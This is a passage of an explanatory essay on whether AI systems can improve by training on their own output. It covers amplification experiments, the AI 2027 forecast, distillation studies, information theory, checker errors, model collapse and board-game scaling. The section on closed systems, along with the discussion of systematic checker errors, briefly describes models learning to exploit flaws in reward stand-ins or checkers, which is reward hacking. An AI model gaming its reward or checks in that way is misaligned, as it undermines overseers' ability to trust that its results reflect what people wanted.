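Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small problems from computer science. A short hand-written program, the splitter, took the place of the person. The model was a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, and its first answers were random. Four processes ran at the same time.

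1. The splitter answered questions with the model's help, and the system recorded each subquestion and each final answer.
2. A second network learned from these records to imitate the splitter.
3. The imitator, again with the model's help, answered many more questions.
4. The model trained on those questions and answers, so that it could answer directly.

The imitator was included to save human effort. In a real application the splitter would be a person, and a network that has learned to ask the questions she would ask can do so millions of times.

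| Task | Typical question | How the splitter divides it | Questions the splitter handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Each of 64 items points to another. Where do you end up after k steps from x? | Take half the steps, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, if x = f(y, z)? | Find y, find z, look up f | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of f over all patterns that match 0\*\*1\*\*? | Put 0 in the first gap, then 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
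| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network? | Find the first stop on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

In a small version of the first task, item 1 points to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2 and 2 to 5. Once the model can answer two-step questions, the splitter can divide a four-step question into two of them. Two steps from 1 lead to 7, and two steps from 7 lead to 5, which is the four-step answer. Once the model has been trained on four-step questions, an eight-step question takes only two calls.

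The shortest path task is more like search than division. To find the first stop on a route, the splitter takes one suggestion from the model and another from the model or at random, then keeps the better one. The model's first suggestions are useless, but choosing the better of two improves them, and the model is then trained on the improved suggestions.

The loop learned all five tasks. It needed at most modestly more training steps than ordinary training on correct answers, and about twice the computation per question. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct examples, whereas the splitter handled between 6,000 and 24,000 questions per task. Christiano and colleagues conclude that learning to divide a problem can take far fewer examples than learning to solve it.

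The researchers acknowledged that their experiments did not test whether people can divide interesting real problems into subquestions, or whether a network could learn such messy divisions. An ordinary program can compute the right answer to every task they used, while IDA is meant for tasks whose right answers nobody can compute. They also chose a mix of training questions that already covered the subquestions the splitter would produce, which would be much harder to arrange for a real subject.

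The set-up also gave the loop true facts and a sound method of combining them, an advantage that matters for general tasks. When the splitter asked a basic factual question, such as which item 4 points to, it received the correct answer immediately, without consulting the model. The results show that a model can go from random answers to correct ones under those conditions, with no one scoring its final answers, but not that it can surpass the people who devised the method.

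### Where the chain might break

The results of real games provided a check on what AlphaGo Zero learned, but a chain of subquestions may have no such check. If the model slightly underestimates the cost of busways and people build on its answers, the next model learns the error as fact. When a reader raised this problem in a comment on Christiano's post, he agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than IDA in general, and said this was part of the reason for the experiments.

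Another reader suggested that IDA also has an anchor, since every chain ends in questions that a person can answer without the model. This is roughly what kept the 2018 experiments from going wrong. But getting those answers right does not test the judgement used to combine them. In the transit example, every figure could be right and the chosen design could still be a mistake.

The post also puts AlphaGo Zero's anchor in the wrong part of the algorithm. It describes the amplification step as tree search plus a rollout, a simulated game played to the end to see who wins. But AlphaGo Zero's search uses no rollouts, and the winner is used only afterwards, in training. So even in Go, the anchor is mostly separate from the search, and copying the search would not supply an anchor for other tasks.

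Another worry is that some thinking may not split into small parts. Suppose a job depends on a mathematical idea that takes a gifted student three months to absorb, but each worker on the team has only one day. The workers can leave each other notes, but one who doesn't understand the idea can only follow the notes blindly. Critics doubt that any number of such workers would arrive at the idea, let alone know when to use it.

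Christiano and colleagues reply that the teamwork doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model do 10 percent better than one, the model still has something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another when a task won't divide into parallel pieces, and they have no rivalries or office politics. Organisations of people have all these problems and still often outperform individuals. Christiano accepts that amplification cannot beat giving a person unlimited time to think, but expects that such a person would reach good enough answers to the questions we face.

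This argument is convincing for a single round. If every round raised the score by 10 percent, the score would more than double by the eighth. But that requires the copies to keep helping, and they seem most likely to stop when a problem needs a new concept. Distillation might help here, because each generation could start with the concepts that the previous one worked out slowly. The five tasks cannot settle whether the gains would continue, since each can be solved entirely by a known way of dividing the problem.

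Errors could also compound. If each step of a 64-step answer in the permutation task were right 99 percent of the time and nothing caught the mistakes, the final answer would be right only about 53 percent of the time. In the experiments, the amplified model was slightly less accurate at each depth than the plain model was one level shallower. But the splitter could answer the shallowest questions without the model, so accuracy on those soon approached 100 percent, which gave the deeper levels reliable answers to build on.

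Majority voting can also catch mistakes before they enter the training data, unless most of the attempts make the same one.

### The language-model version

By 2025 amplification no longer needed a person to split the questions. Developers had trained models such as OpenAI's o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and these models did much better at mathematics and programming when they wrote more. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, explains how this could drive the loop. A developer starts with a model M0, such as GPT-4o, and amplifies it by having it reason at length. The developer then trains M1 to give the same final answers without the reasoning. M1 then reasons at length, and the developer trains M2 on its answers.

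Ord thought the process might greatly improve a language model, as it did AlphaGo Zero, but also wrote that it was "not at all clear whether this would work". Progress might level off quickly, each round might take too long, or the method might need years of engineering. Absorbing each round might also require a rapidly growing number of parameters, in which case a model of fixed size would stop improving early. The Forethought essay adds that extra thinking helps some tasks far more than others. The best candidates are tasks whose solutions a program can check and tasks that take people a long time.

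The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simpler, related loop that trains the model on those of its many attempts that reach the correct answer. This makes a single attempt more reliable, but the model still writes out its reasoning, so it isn't learning to answer without it.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known forecast built on IDA. In its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain makes the method work at scale in March 2027. OpenBrain's model thinks for longer, uses tools and consults other copies of itself, and often finds mistakes or new ideas in the process. The company collects many research attempts, each labelled a success or failure, and creates a superhuman programmer by using reinforcement learning to train the model to reach in one step what had taken it many.

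Programming has tests, so this part of the scenario stays fairly close to what Ord described. *AI 2027* acknowledges that earlier versions of the method worked on mathematics and code because those tasks offer some ground truth. It then goes further and assumes that by 2027 models judge subjective matters, such as the quality of a piece of work, well enough to extend the loop to many other tasks. If that assumption fails, the method still produces a strong programmer but no longer leads to general ability. Even in the scenario, the company's model has trouble acquiring "research taste", the ability to choose what to study, because feedback is slow and data is scarce.

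The scenario introduces the method with the claim that self-improvement for general intelligence had already seen minor successes, and it links to the 2018 experiments. One reader objected that five narrow algorithmic tasks are not evidence about general intelligence, as the researchers themselves had said. Another replied that the claim is only background and the forecast doesn't depend on it. The first reader is right about the wording, because the 2018 model learned each task separately and no general ability improved. But the forecast depends on what happens to later models, so the weakness of the old evidence doesn't refute it.

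### How much of the gain survives distillation

Recent experiments measure what Ord could only speculate about. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two models reason at length about questions with a fixed set of possible answers. Each model's reasoning ended with a probability for each option. The researchers then trained each model to give its own final probabilities in the first fragment of text it writes, before any reasoning, without using an answer key or a stronger teacher.

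In *PaceReasoner*, Jia, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also trained their model without an answer key. The model answered each question several times, sometimes with reasoning and sometimes directly. A direct answer earned more reward when it matched the most common answer among those reached with reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent for both studies.

| Model | Questions | Direct, before training | With reasoning, before training | Direct, after training | Source |
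|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | JEVal (fixed choices, ten fields) | 61.4 | 70.7 | 71.9 | Duan and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-27B | JEVal | 73.8 | 79.5 | 79.2 | Duan and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | CSQA (common sense, multiple choice) | 39.1 | 77.0 | 82.5 | Jia and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GPQA-Diamond (hard science, multiple choice) | 24.2 | 29.8 | 36.4 | Jia and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GSM8K (school word problems) | 28.5 | 72.1 | 46.0 | Jia and colleagues |
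| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH-500 (competition problems) | 34.6 | 61.8 | 37.2 | Jia and colleagues |

On multiple-choice questions, the trained models keep nearly all of the gain from reasoning when they answer directly. Qwen3.8-27B kept about 96 percent of it and answered in about a tenth of a second. In the other multiple-choice rows, the trained model's direct answers beat the original model's reasoned ones. But training closed only about 40 percent of the gap between direct and reasoned answers on GSM8K, and only about 10 percent on MATH-500.

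This is probably because the steps of a calculation have to happen in order. *AI 2027* explains, in another context, that a language model of the usual design can carry out only as many steps in a row as it has layers before it must write something down and read it back. Choosing the sensible answer to an everyday question may fit within that limit, but a ten-line calculation often won't unless the model has learned a shortcut.

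In Duan and colleagues' tests, the untrained models could lose marks for invalid answers, while the trained ones could choose only among valid options, so part of the gain may come from the format. In Jia and colleagues' tests, the untrained model often reasoned even when told not to. It wrote an average of 206 fragments of reasoning before its "direct" answers on MATH-500, compared with 14 after training, so the table understates what it learned there. They also trained the model on the test questions, though without the answers, and report that the improvement carries over to other question sets.

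A model that gives good single answers can still do poorly on tasks with many steps. Duan and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that makes decisions in one step, on long tasks that require a series of tools. Letting Jev choose each action cut the typical time but lowered the success rate, because small mistakes accumulated.

Christiano's original idea of many copies working together has had more mixed results. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had five copies of a model debate each problem, then trained a single model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The trained model improved by 4.8 percent on average and did only slightly worse than the full debate. It improved by 1 to 3 percent on average on kinds of problems it hadn't trained on. It improved least on medical questions, which depend mostly on knowing facts.

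This is weaker evidence for self-improvement than it looks. Luo and colleagues used an answer key to select the reasoning, and the models they trained were mostly smaller than the ones that debated, so some of the gain may come from small models learning from larger ones. In their pilot study, training on the final answers alone generalised poorly. Their model learned to reason like the group rather than to give the group's answer immediately.

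It is also unclear how much the debate itself adds. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate with a single answer across 23 small models and found gains of 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three of four tasks. But when each model used the same computation to produce nine independent answers and take a majority vote, debate had no advantage on any task, and voting was 2.3 points better on common-sense questions. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that debate always made the agents less accurate on common-sense questions. More calls to a model usually help, but debate between copies can spread errors as well as correct them.

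Multi-hop questions, which require a model to find several facts and connect them, test Christiano's idea more closely than debate does because they can be split into parts. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that one model working alone did better on them than a team given the same amount of thinking, even though such questions seem well suited to a team. This result favours long reasoning over teams as a form of amplification, but doesn't count against amplification itself.

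For the loop to continue, the trained model must also still benefit from thinking, and in two studies self-distillation reduced that benefit. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports an experiment in which a copy of Qwen3-4B that could see worked solutions taught a copy that could not. When the student reasoned at length during training, its later scores on three mathematics contests fell by 8 to 11 percentage points, even though it could reason during the tests. Switching reasoning off during training prevented most of the loss.

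*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that self-distillation made Qwen3-8B's reasoning shorter and removed many of its expressions of doubt. On unfamiliar contest problems, the model fell below its starting level, while ordinary reinforcement learning left performance on the same problems largely stable. The paper's explanation is that a teacher model that has seen the solution has no reason to express doubt, but the student model must work without the solution and needs to recognize when it may be wrong.

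Jia and colleagues avoided this damage by adjusting the rewards so that neither long reasoning nor direct answers could crowd out the other. The accuracy of long reasoning on MATH-500 rose from 61.8 to 77.8 percent. Training the model on the majority vote of its own answers, with no special attention to direct ones, raised it to 79.8 percent. On competition mathematics, the model became much better at long reasoning, but its direct answers hardly changed. A second round would start from a model that reasons better but still has to write out its work.

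## Where improvement comes from when no human data is added

Jia and colleagues reported tests in which a model became much better at competition mathematics after training on the majority vote of its own answers, although nobody told it which answers were right. It is hard to see how a system that receives nothing from outside could end up with more knowledge than it started with.

### The objection from information theory

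The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, makes this suspicion precise. Let W be something we want to know, X the data we have about it, and Y anything we compute from X alone. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose W is the grammatical gender of every French noun and X is a model's training text. If the text gives no hint of a noun's gender, nothing the model writes for itself can reveal it, however long it thinks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that self-training cannot create information the model lacks, and ask why it should help at all.

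AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and a short training program, and ended with superhuman play and megabytes of learned parameters. Yet it learned almost nothing by the two standard measures of information, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). Shannon information, which the inequality uses, measures uncertainty about random events. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so there is no randomness and no Shannon information to gain. The inequality therefore holds for AlphaZero, but only trivially, because both sides are zero. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. It is also small for AlphaZero's network, because the short training program produces the network.

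### Information that takes computation to reach

Both measures assume unlimited computing power. With it, a computer could find perfect play in Go by following every possible game to its end, but no real computer can, and nobody can tell the best move just by reading the rules. For a player with limited time, a network that immediately picks strong moves is far more useful than the rulebook, even though the rules determine everything the network has learned.

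Finzi and colleagues built a measure that takes the limit into account. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they look for the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of further bits needed to record the data X, given the program's predictions. The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that an observer with that much computing time can learn. The bits left in the second term look random to that observer.

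On this measure, computation can create information. Finzi and colleagues prove this for the random part, using generators that stretch a short seed into a long string no fast program can tell from true randomness. That theorem alone wouldn't help a learner, since there is nothing to learn from noise. Their evidence for learnable structure comes from experiments with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the outcome. The models soon learned everything they could from rule 15 and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving as training continued, and the data had high epiplexity. The three rules are equally simple and took the same amount of computation, so computation can produce something worth learning but often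 doesn't.

Finzi and colleagues argue that AlphaZero's knowledge of openings and tactics is structure of this kind. They also warn that what a model learns from high-epiplexity data may not be useful for a particular task.

A system can improve at Go without new human data because everything about Go follows from its rules. In a comment on *Bootstrapping Language Models* (harsimony, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, the essayist Gwern contrasts this with French vocabulary, which is arbitrary and can't be worked out by thinking. Gwern also describes how a small version of GPT-3 became much better at translating into French after training on a few translations by a larger version, even though they contained very little information about French. On Gwern's reading, the small model already had most of the French it needed but couldn't reliably identify the task from the prompt, and the training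 fixed that.

So a model can improve by working out consequences of what it knows, or by using more reliably an ability it already has. An outside checker adds another source of improvement. Answers selected by running a test depend on the test as well as on the model, so the inequality no longer limits them to what the model knew. But a single pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, so learning an arbitrary fact this way can take many attempts.

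### The gap between generating and checking

Checking a finished sudoku for repeated numbers is easier than solving it. If a model is likewise better at judging answers than producing them, it can select its own better answers and train on those. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measurable quantity in *Mind the Gap*.

Let J(M) be the average score of model M's answers, and let M_C stand for the same answers after a checker C has discarded the ones it rates poorly. The generation-verification gap is

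gap(M, C) = J(M_C) − J(M)

If the next model, M′, imitates the selected answers to within an error of ε in average score, then

J(M′) − J(M) ≥ gap(M, C) − ε

Training a model on its own answers, selected by a checker, is guaranteed to improve it only if the answers vary in quality, the checker favours the better ones, and training loses less quality than selection gained. The checker can be the same model, prompted to grade the answers.

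Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and graded each answer once. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from their own grades. In larger models given a suitable grading prompt, the gap, as a share of the remaining room for improvement, grew steadily with pretraining compute. Trivia and 4 × 4 sudoku gave different results. The table shows accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points for three sizes of Qwen-2. For trivia, it uses the better of two grading thresholds.

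| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

Recognising the right answer to a trivia question takes the same knowledge as recalling it, so a model gains almost nothing by grading its own answers. In sudoku, the largest model nearly tripled its accuracy by selecting among its own answers, while the smaller ones gained nothing. A sudoku grid is easy to check in theory, but the model has to be able to do the checking. Song and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data of most models included many examples of mathematics being checked, but little sudoku.

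With the same checker and a stronger generating model, the gap shrank, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. A checker that cannot improve will become less useful as the model improves, which is a problem for the third premise, that the checker stays right beyond human ability.

Song and colleagues also repeated the loop on school word problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Single answers improved, but pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves, fell for large k. They attribute this drop to the models failing to recognise some rare correct answers, which training then removed. Part of the first round's improvement came from learning to write answers in the required format.

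### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues studied the simplest way for a model to check itself, which is to grade each answer by the probability the model gives it. A model can easily compute the probability of any given answer, but finding its most probable answer is much harder because it writes one token at a time.

Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60 percent of the time and with B 40 percent. After A, it is equally likely to continue in any of three ways, so each complete answer has a probability of 20 percent. After B, it continues in one particular way 90 percent of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36 percent. A model that always takes the most likely next step starts with A and misses its most probable answer, which starts with B. Huang and colleagues call training that moves a model towards the answers it rates highest "sharpening". In their formal version, for all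 but a fraction ε of questions, a sharpened model gives the answer that was most probable before training at least 1 − δ of the time.

The cost depends on how often the original model π already produces that answer, y\*, which they express as the coverage coefficient

C = E[1 / π(y\* | x)]

averaged over questions x. If y\* has a probability of 1 in 100, the model needs about 100 attempts to produce it once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only by sampling answers and reading their probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to C/ε², apart from factors that depend on the range of models training can choose from and on logarithms. Drawing many answers, keeping the most probable and training on it comes close to this minimum. The proof assumes that the model is able to represent the selected answers. It also offers little comfort when C is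 large, and C can grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely answers can sometimes avoid the dependence on C. The proof needs stronger assumptions, including a clear margin between the best answer and the second-best. For one simple class of models, the improvement is exponential.

None of these theorems shows that the most probable answer is correct, so Huang and colleagues tested that separately. They had models write 50 answers to each question and took the most probable one. In every combination of model and task, this was more accurate than taking a single answer at random. It was often more accurate than the usual method, which chooses the most likely next fragment of text at each step, but sometimes less. Weak models gave high probability to wrong answers, and some models favored short answers that skipped the reasoning.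 Training on the selected answers raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19 percent on competition mathematics, 12 percent on logic questions and 2 percent on school word problems, relative to its usual answers. These figures come from the best point in each training run, so they somewhat overstate the gains.

A model's confidence can also be no help in choosing among its answers. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a network to predict the eigenvalues of small matrices, which an ordinary program can compute exactly. The network's usual answer was within 1 percent of the truth 20.2 percent of the time. Its 50 leading candidates included a correct answer 60.4 percent of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was correct only 19.2 percent of the time. An outside checker could have tripled the network's accuracy by picking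 out the correct candidates.

Sharpening also has a fixed endpoint, because the original model determines which answer is most probable. Once the model gives that answer reliably, it learns nothing from another round. Gwern makes the same point about training on a majority vote, which "only works once". RLVR with an outside checker has no such fixed endpoint, though only experiments can show how much further it gets in practice.

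### What a closed system needs

One of Schaul's three conditions for a closed system to keep improving is good feedback, which is a problem because the people who judge the system's performance are outside it. The system has to work from a stand-in for what they want, such as a reward function or a learned critic. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system's behaviour to earn more reward without correcting the reward itself, so a small mismatch between the stand-in and what people want persists, and the system may learn to exploit it.

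Even with good feedback, a system may not get broad enough experience, because a critic can rank only the behaviour the system tries. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones showed this problem. Schaul treats a shortage of computation or memory as temporary, partly because reinforcement learning has repeatedly solved hard problems once it had enough of both.

In 2024 Schaul thought that no existing way of training language models gave good enough feedback for a closed system. Training a model to predict the next word ties it to real text, but this is a poor guide to usefulness and cannot take the model beyond that text. People's preferences are what the judges want, but collecting them means the system is no longer closed. A model trained to predict those preferences can provide feedback within a closed system, but other models can learn to exploit its errors.

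As a remedy, Schaul proposes having the system play many narrow language games, each with its own reliable scoring rule, and judging only whether playing a game does more good than harm. A scoring rule for one debate or negotiation game is easier to design than one for everything. But something still has to decide which games are worth playing, and Schaul concedes that a system choosing and inventing its own games would have no well-defined feedback for that decision.

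### Random and systematic checker errors

A checker doesn't have to be perfect to improve a model. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 10 percent of the time, and a checker passes 90 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker passes 90 of the 100 right ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones. 67 percent of the accepted answers are right, and a model that learns to reproduce them will be right 67 percent of the time.

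Suppose a checker accepts 90 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. If its errors are independent from round to round, each round of selection multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.90/0.05 = 18. Odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1 after one round and 36 to 1 after two, a probability of about 97 percent.

A checker might instead judge perfectly except that it always passes one kind of wrong answer, which makes up 5 percent of all the model's outputs. Out of 1,000 answers, it passes the 100 right ones and 50 wrong ones, so the accepted answers are again 67 percent right. In the next round, however, every wrong answer is of the kind the checker passes, so it accepts everything and the share of right answers stays at 67 percent.

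| Right answers after | Fresh errors | One blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 round | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 rounds | 97.3% | 66.7% |
| 3 rounds | 99.8% | 66.7% |

Testing the checkers before training would not reveal the danger. On the original model's answers, the checker with the blind spot passes 5.6 percent of wrong answers and rejects no right ones, so it looks better overall than the other checker. After one round of training, it passes every wrong answer the model gives. A checker's error rate depends on the answers it judges, and training changes those answers.

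*Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines an error as random if, among answers that are equally right or wrong, it does not depend on the question or the answer. A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a keyword, and a model can learn to produce that feature. Under a common form of RLVR, random errors multiply the training signal by

1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that pass and ρ⁻ is the share of right answers that fail. For the first checker this comes to 0.85, so learning is slower but still goes in the right direction. Systematic errors have more varied effects. In the controlled experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), training slowed, levelled off or broke down altogether, depending on the type of error.

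Repeating a check removes random errors. If an answer has to pass the first checker twice, and the checker's errors are independent each time, a single round takes the model to 97 percent. Repetition doesn't fix the blind spot, but a different checker that doesn't share it can help. Song and colleagues found that three ways of asking a model to grade its own answers agreed only weakly with one another. For the largest Qwen-2 model, no single method produced a gap of more than 2.5 percentage points, but keeping only the answers that passed all three produced a gap of 3.7.

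The example also assumes that the model has some chance of answering each question correctly. If it always solved a tenth of the questions and never solved the rest, its average would still be 10 percent, but selection would find no right answers to the rest and could teach the model nothing about them.

### Why models degrade on unselected output

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studied models that train on one another's output without any selection. It defined model collapse as each generation's output polluting the next generation's training data, so that later models misrepresent the original data. Rare things disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions some fact, and the next model trains on 1,000 documents that the current one generates. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 37 percent,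 and if none does, no later model can recover it. After enough generations, even a perfect learner produces the same thing every time.

The mathematics assumes that each model trains only on the output of the one before. (*Author Correction* (2025), by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, fixes a misprint of this assumption in the published version.) In an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model, later generations wrote some text that the original would never have produced. But according to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, performance on real text worsened at first and then levelled off, with perplexity 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's level. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original data in each round, the damage was minor.

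News coverage turned this into a prediction that AI-written text would ruin future models. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some of the definitions conflict, so the same result can count as collapse in one paper and not in another. They argue that the most alarming forecasts depend on developers throwing away all their earlier data each time they train a new model, which developers don't do. They still take the loss of rare cases seriously. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that replacing the data led towards collapse, whereas adding each generation's output to the original data kept the error below a fixed limit however many generations followed. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) extends the analysis to groups of models that learn from one another, and finds that a model can train entirely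 on synthetic data without collapsing if its sources are stable.

Keeping old data stops a model from getting worse, but for it to get better something has to separate good output from bad. Feng and colleagues worked out how good the separation must be in a simple case. If a checker passes a share φ of right answers and ψ of wrong ones, the largest share of wrong answers that training can tolerate is

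p\* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

At the threshold p\*, half of the accepted answers are right and half are wrong. Without selection, φ and ψ both equal 1, so p\* is 50 percent. If the checker passes 90 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones, training can still succeed with up to 94.7 percent wrong answers before selection. The new model becomes perfectly accurate if the share of wrong answers is below the threshold, and gets every answer wrong if it is above. The change is this abrupt because the theorem assumes unlimited data, only two possible labels and a checker that selects each example independently. Under these conditions, a simple classifier needs only a small majority of right answers, but the guarantee doesn't extend to a model that writes proofs or essays.

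Feng and colleagues then tried selection on the eigenvalue problem and on news summaries written by Llama-2, a language model from Meta. Networks trained on unselected output did worse than the model that produced it, even with more data. With selection, even by imperfect checkers, they could do better than that model. Llama-3, a more capable successor, was worse than Llama-2 at selecting Llama-2's summaries, but in Song and colleagues' mathematics tests stronger checkers widened the gap. A checker's general ability is therefore only a rough guide to how well it will select on a given task.

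*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset of generated data was more useful than a full human-written dataset. But in *Spend Wisely* (2025), models that trained on a fixed amount of reward-selected data each round improved at first and then got worse. Increasing the amount each round usually kept models improving, although some still declined after very long training.

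## What a model of fixed size can gain from training on its own output

The second premise is that a model of fixed size can learn much of what amplification finds. If the model has no capacity left to learn, careful selection achieves nothing. Board games allow a clean test because researchers can train networks of many sizes on one game and compare them all with perfect play.

### How size limits a network

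In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and the networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. The Hex program MoHex can play perfectly on boards this small, so Jones gave perfect play a rating of zero and weaker players negative ratings.

Each network's rating followed an S-shaped curve, from random play up to a plateau. The best rating any network reached with a given amount of training computation rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in computation, until the rating reached zero. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. The widest network Jones used on the smallest board had 2 neurons per layer, and the widest on the largest board had 1,024.

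No network can do better than perfect play, and a small one may level off below it. Human level sets no such limit, because it depends on how well people happen to play, and the training procedure is the same below it as above it. Jones saw no jump or stall anywhere on the way to perfect play. Whether a network levels off below or above human level depends on whether it is large enough for its game.

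Human level could still matter for a language model, because people wrote its pretraining text, most of the problems it trains on and many of the reference answers. Progress might slow near human level if good problems or reliable checks ran out there. The third or fourth premise would then be wrong, and a bigger model would not fix the slowdown.

Jones also measured how far training can replace search. A network trained with ten times the computation needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. If a network needs to search 450 positions per move to reach some rating, one trained with ten times the computation needs about 30, and one trained with a hundred times needs about 2. Training can't replace any more search once the network searches only one position. These figures compare networks of different sizes, so they overstate how much more training would help a network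 of fixed size.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) fitted similar laws to two small games, Connect Four and Pentago, and extended them to DeepMind's programs. The paper leaves open whether the laws carry over to Go and chess. If they do, DeepMind could have trained stronger players in the same time by using networks up to 100 times larger. In that case, AlphaGo Zero became superhuman with a network far smaller than the best size for its training time.

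### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how closely a single network can match a strong search program without searching. They took positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, evaluate every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations. Transformers with up to 270 million parameters learned to predict a move's evaluation from the position alone. To play, the network rates each legal move once and picks the one with the highest rating.

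The table gives ratings from a tournament between these networks, their teacher and two programs that learned by self-play (AlphaZero and its open-source relative Leela Chess Zero).

| Player | Search | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move (the teacher) | Yes | 2,711 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2,299 |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | No | 2,259 |
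| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2,025 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2,858 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2,418 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2,470 |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1,992 |

The largest transformer finished 412 Elo points behind its teacher, Stockfish, which would score about 91 percent against it by the usual Elo formula. Leela and AlphaZero lose similar amounts, 440 and 478 points, when they play without search. Search added far more to AlphaGo Zero's rating in Go, though AlphaGo Zero also had much more time per move.

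Larger networks did better, but with diminishing returns. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters gained 234 points, and then doubling the network's size gained only 40 more. With the number of parameters held constant, adding layers stopped helping at around 16. Ruoss and colleagues do not know whether a still larger network would close the gap.

The same transformer earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess in blitz, a fast form of chess. It did so with some help from search. The network sometimes failed to make progress in winning positions because it rated many moves as equally good, so when its five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99 percent, the program played the move chosen by Stockfish, which uses search. The rating may also have benefited from people's tendency to resign lost games that other programs would play on.

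A fixed teacher limits this kind of training, since a network that imitates Stockfish is unlikely to become much better than Stockfish. Self-play has no such limit and produces similar networks. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a recent Leela network, BT4, also reaches grandmaster level when it picks moves without search. Distillation can evidently take a network of fixed size to the top of human blitz chess, although the network remains weaker on its own than with search.

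### Expert iteration on language models

Expert iteration works for language models if repeated attempts and a checker replace the tree search. In STaR, published in 2022, Zelikman and colleagues trained a model in rounds on its own correct solutions. When the model failed a question, they showed it the right answer and asked for reasoning that led there, so it could still learn from the question. ReST-EM, a 2023 method from Google DeepMind, left out this step and used larger models. Training on the models' own correct solutions worked better than training on solutions written by people, but the gains faded after a few rounds.

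DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, replaced the separate rounds with continuous reinforcement learning. It started from a base model, had no worked solutions to copy, and learned from wrong attempts as well as right ones. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training took 100,000 hours of processor time, or 3.75 percent of the computation used for pretraining.

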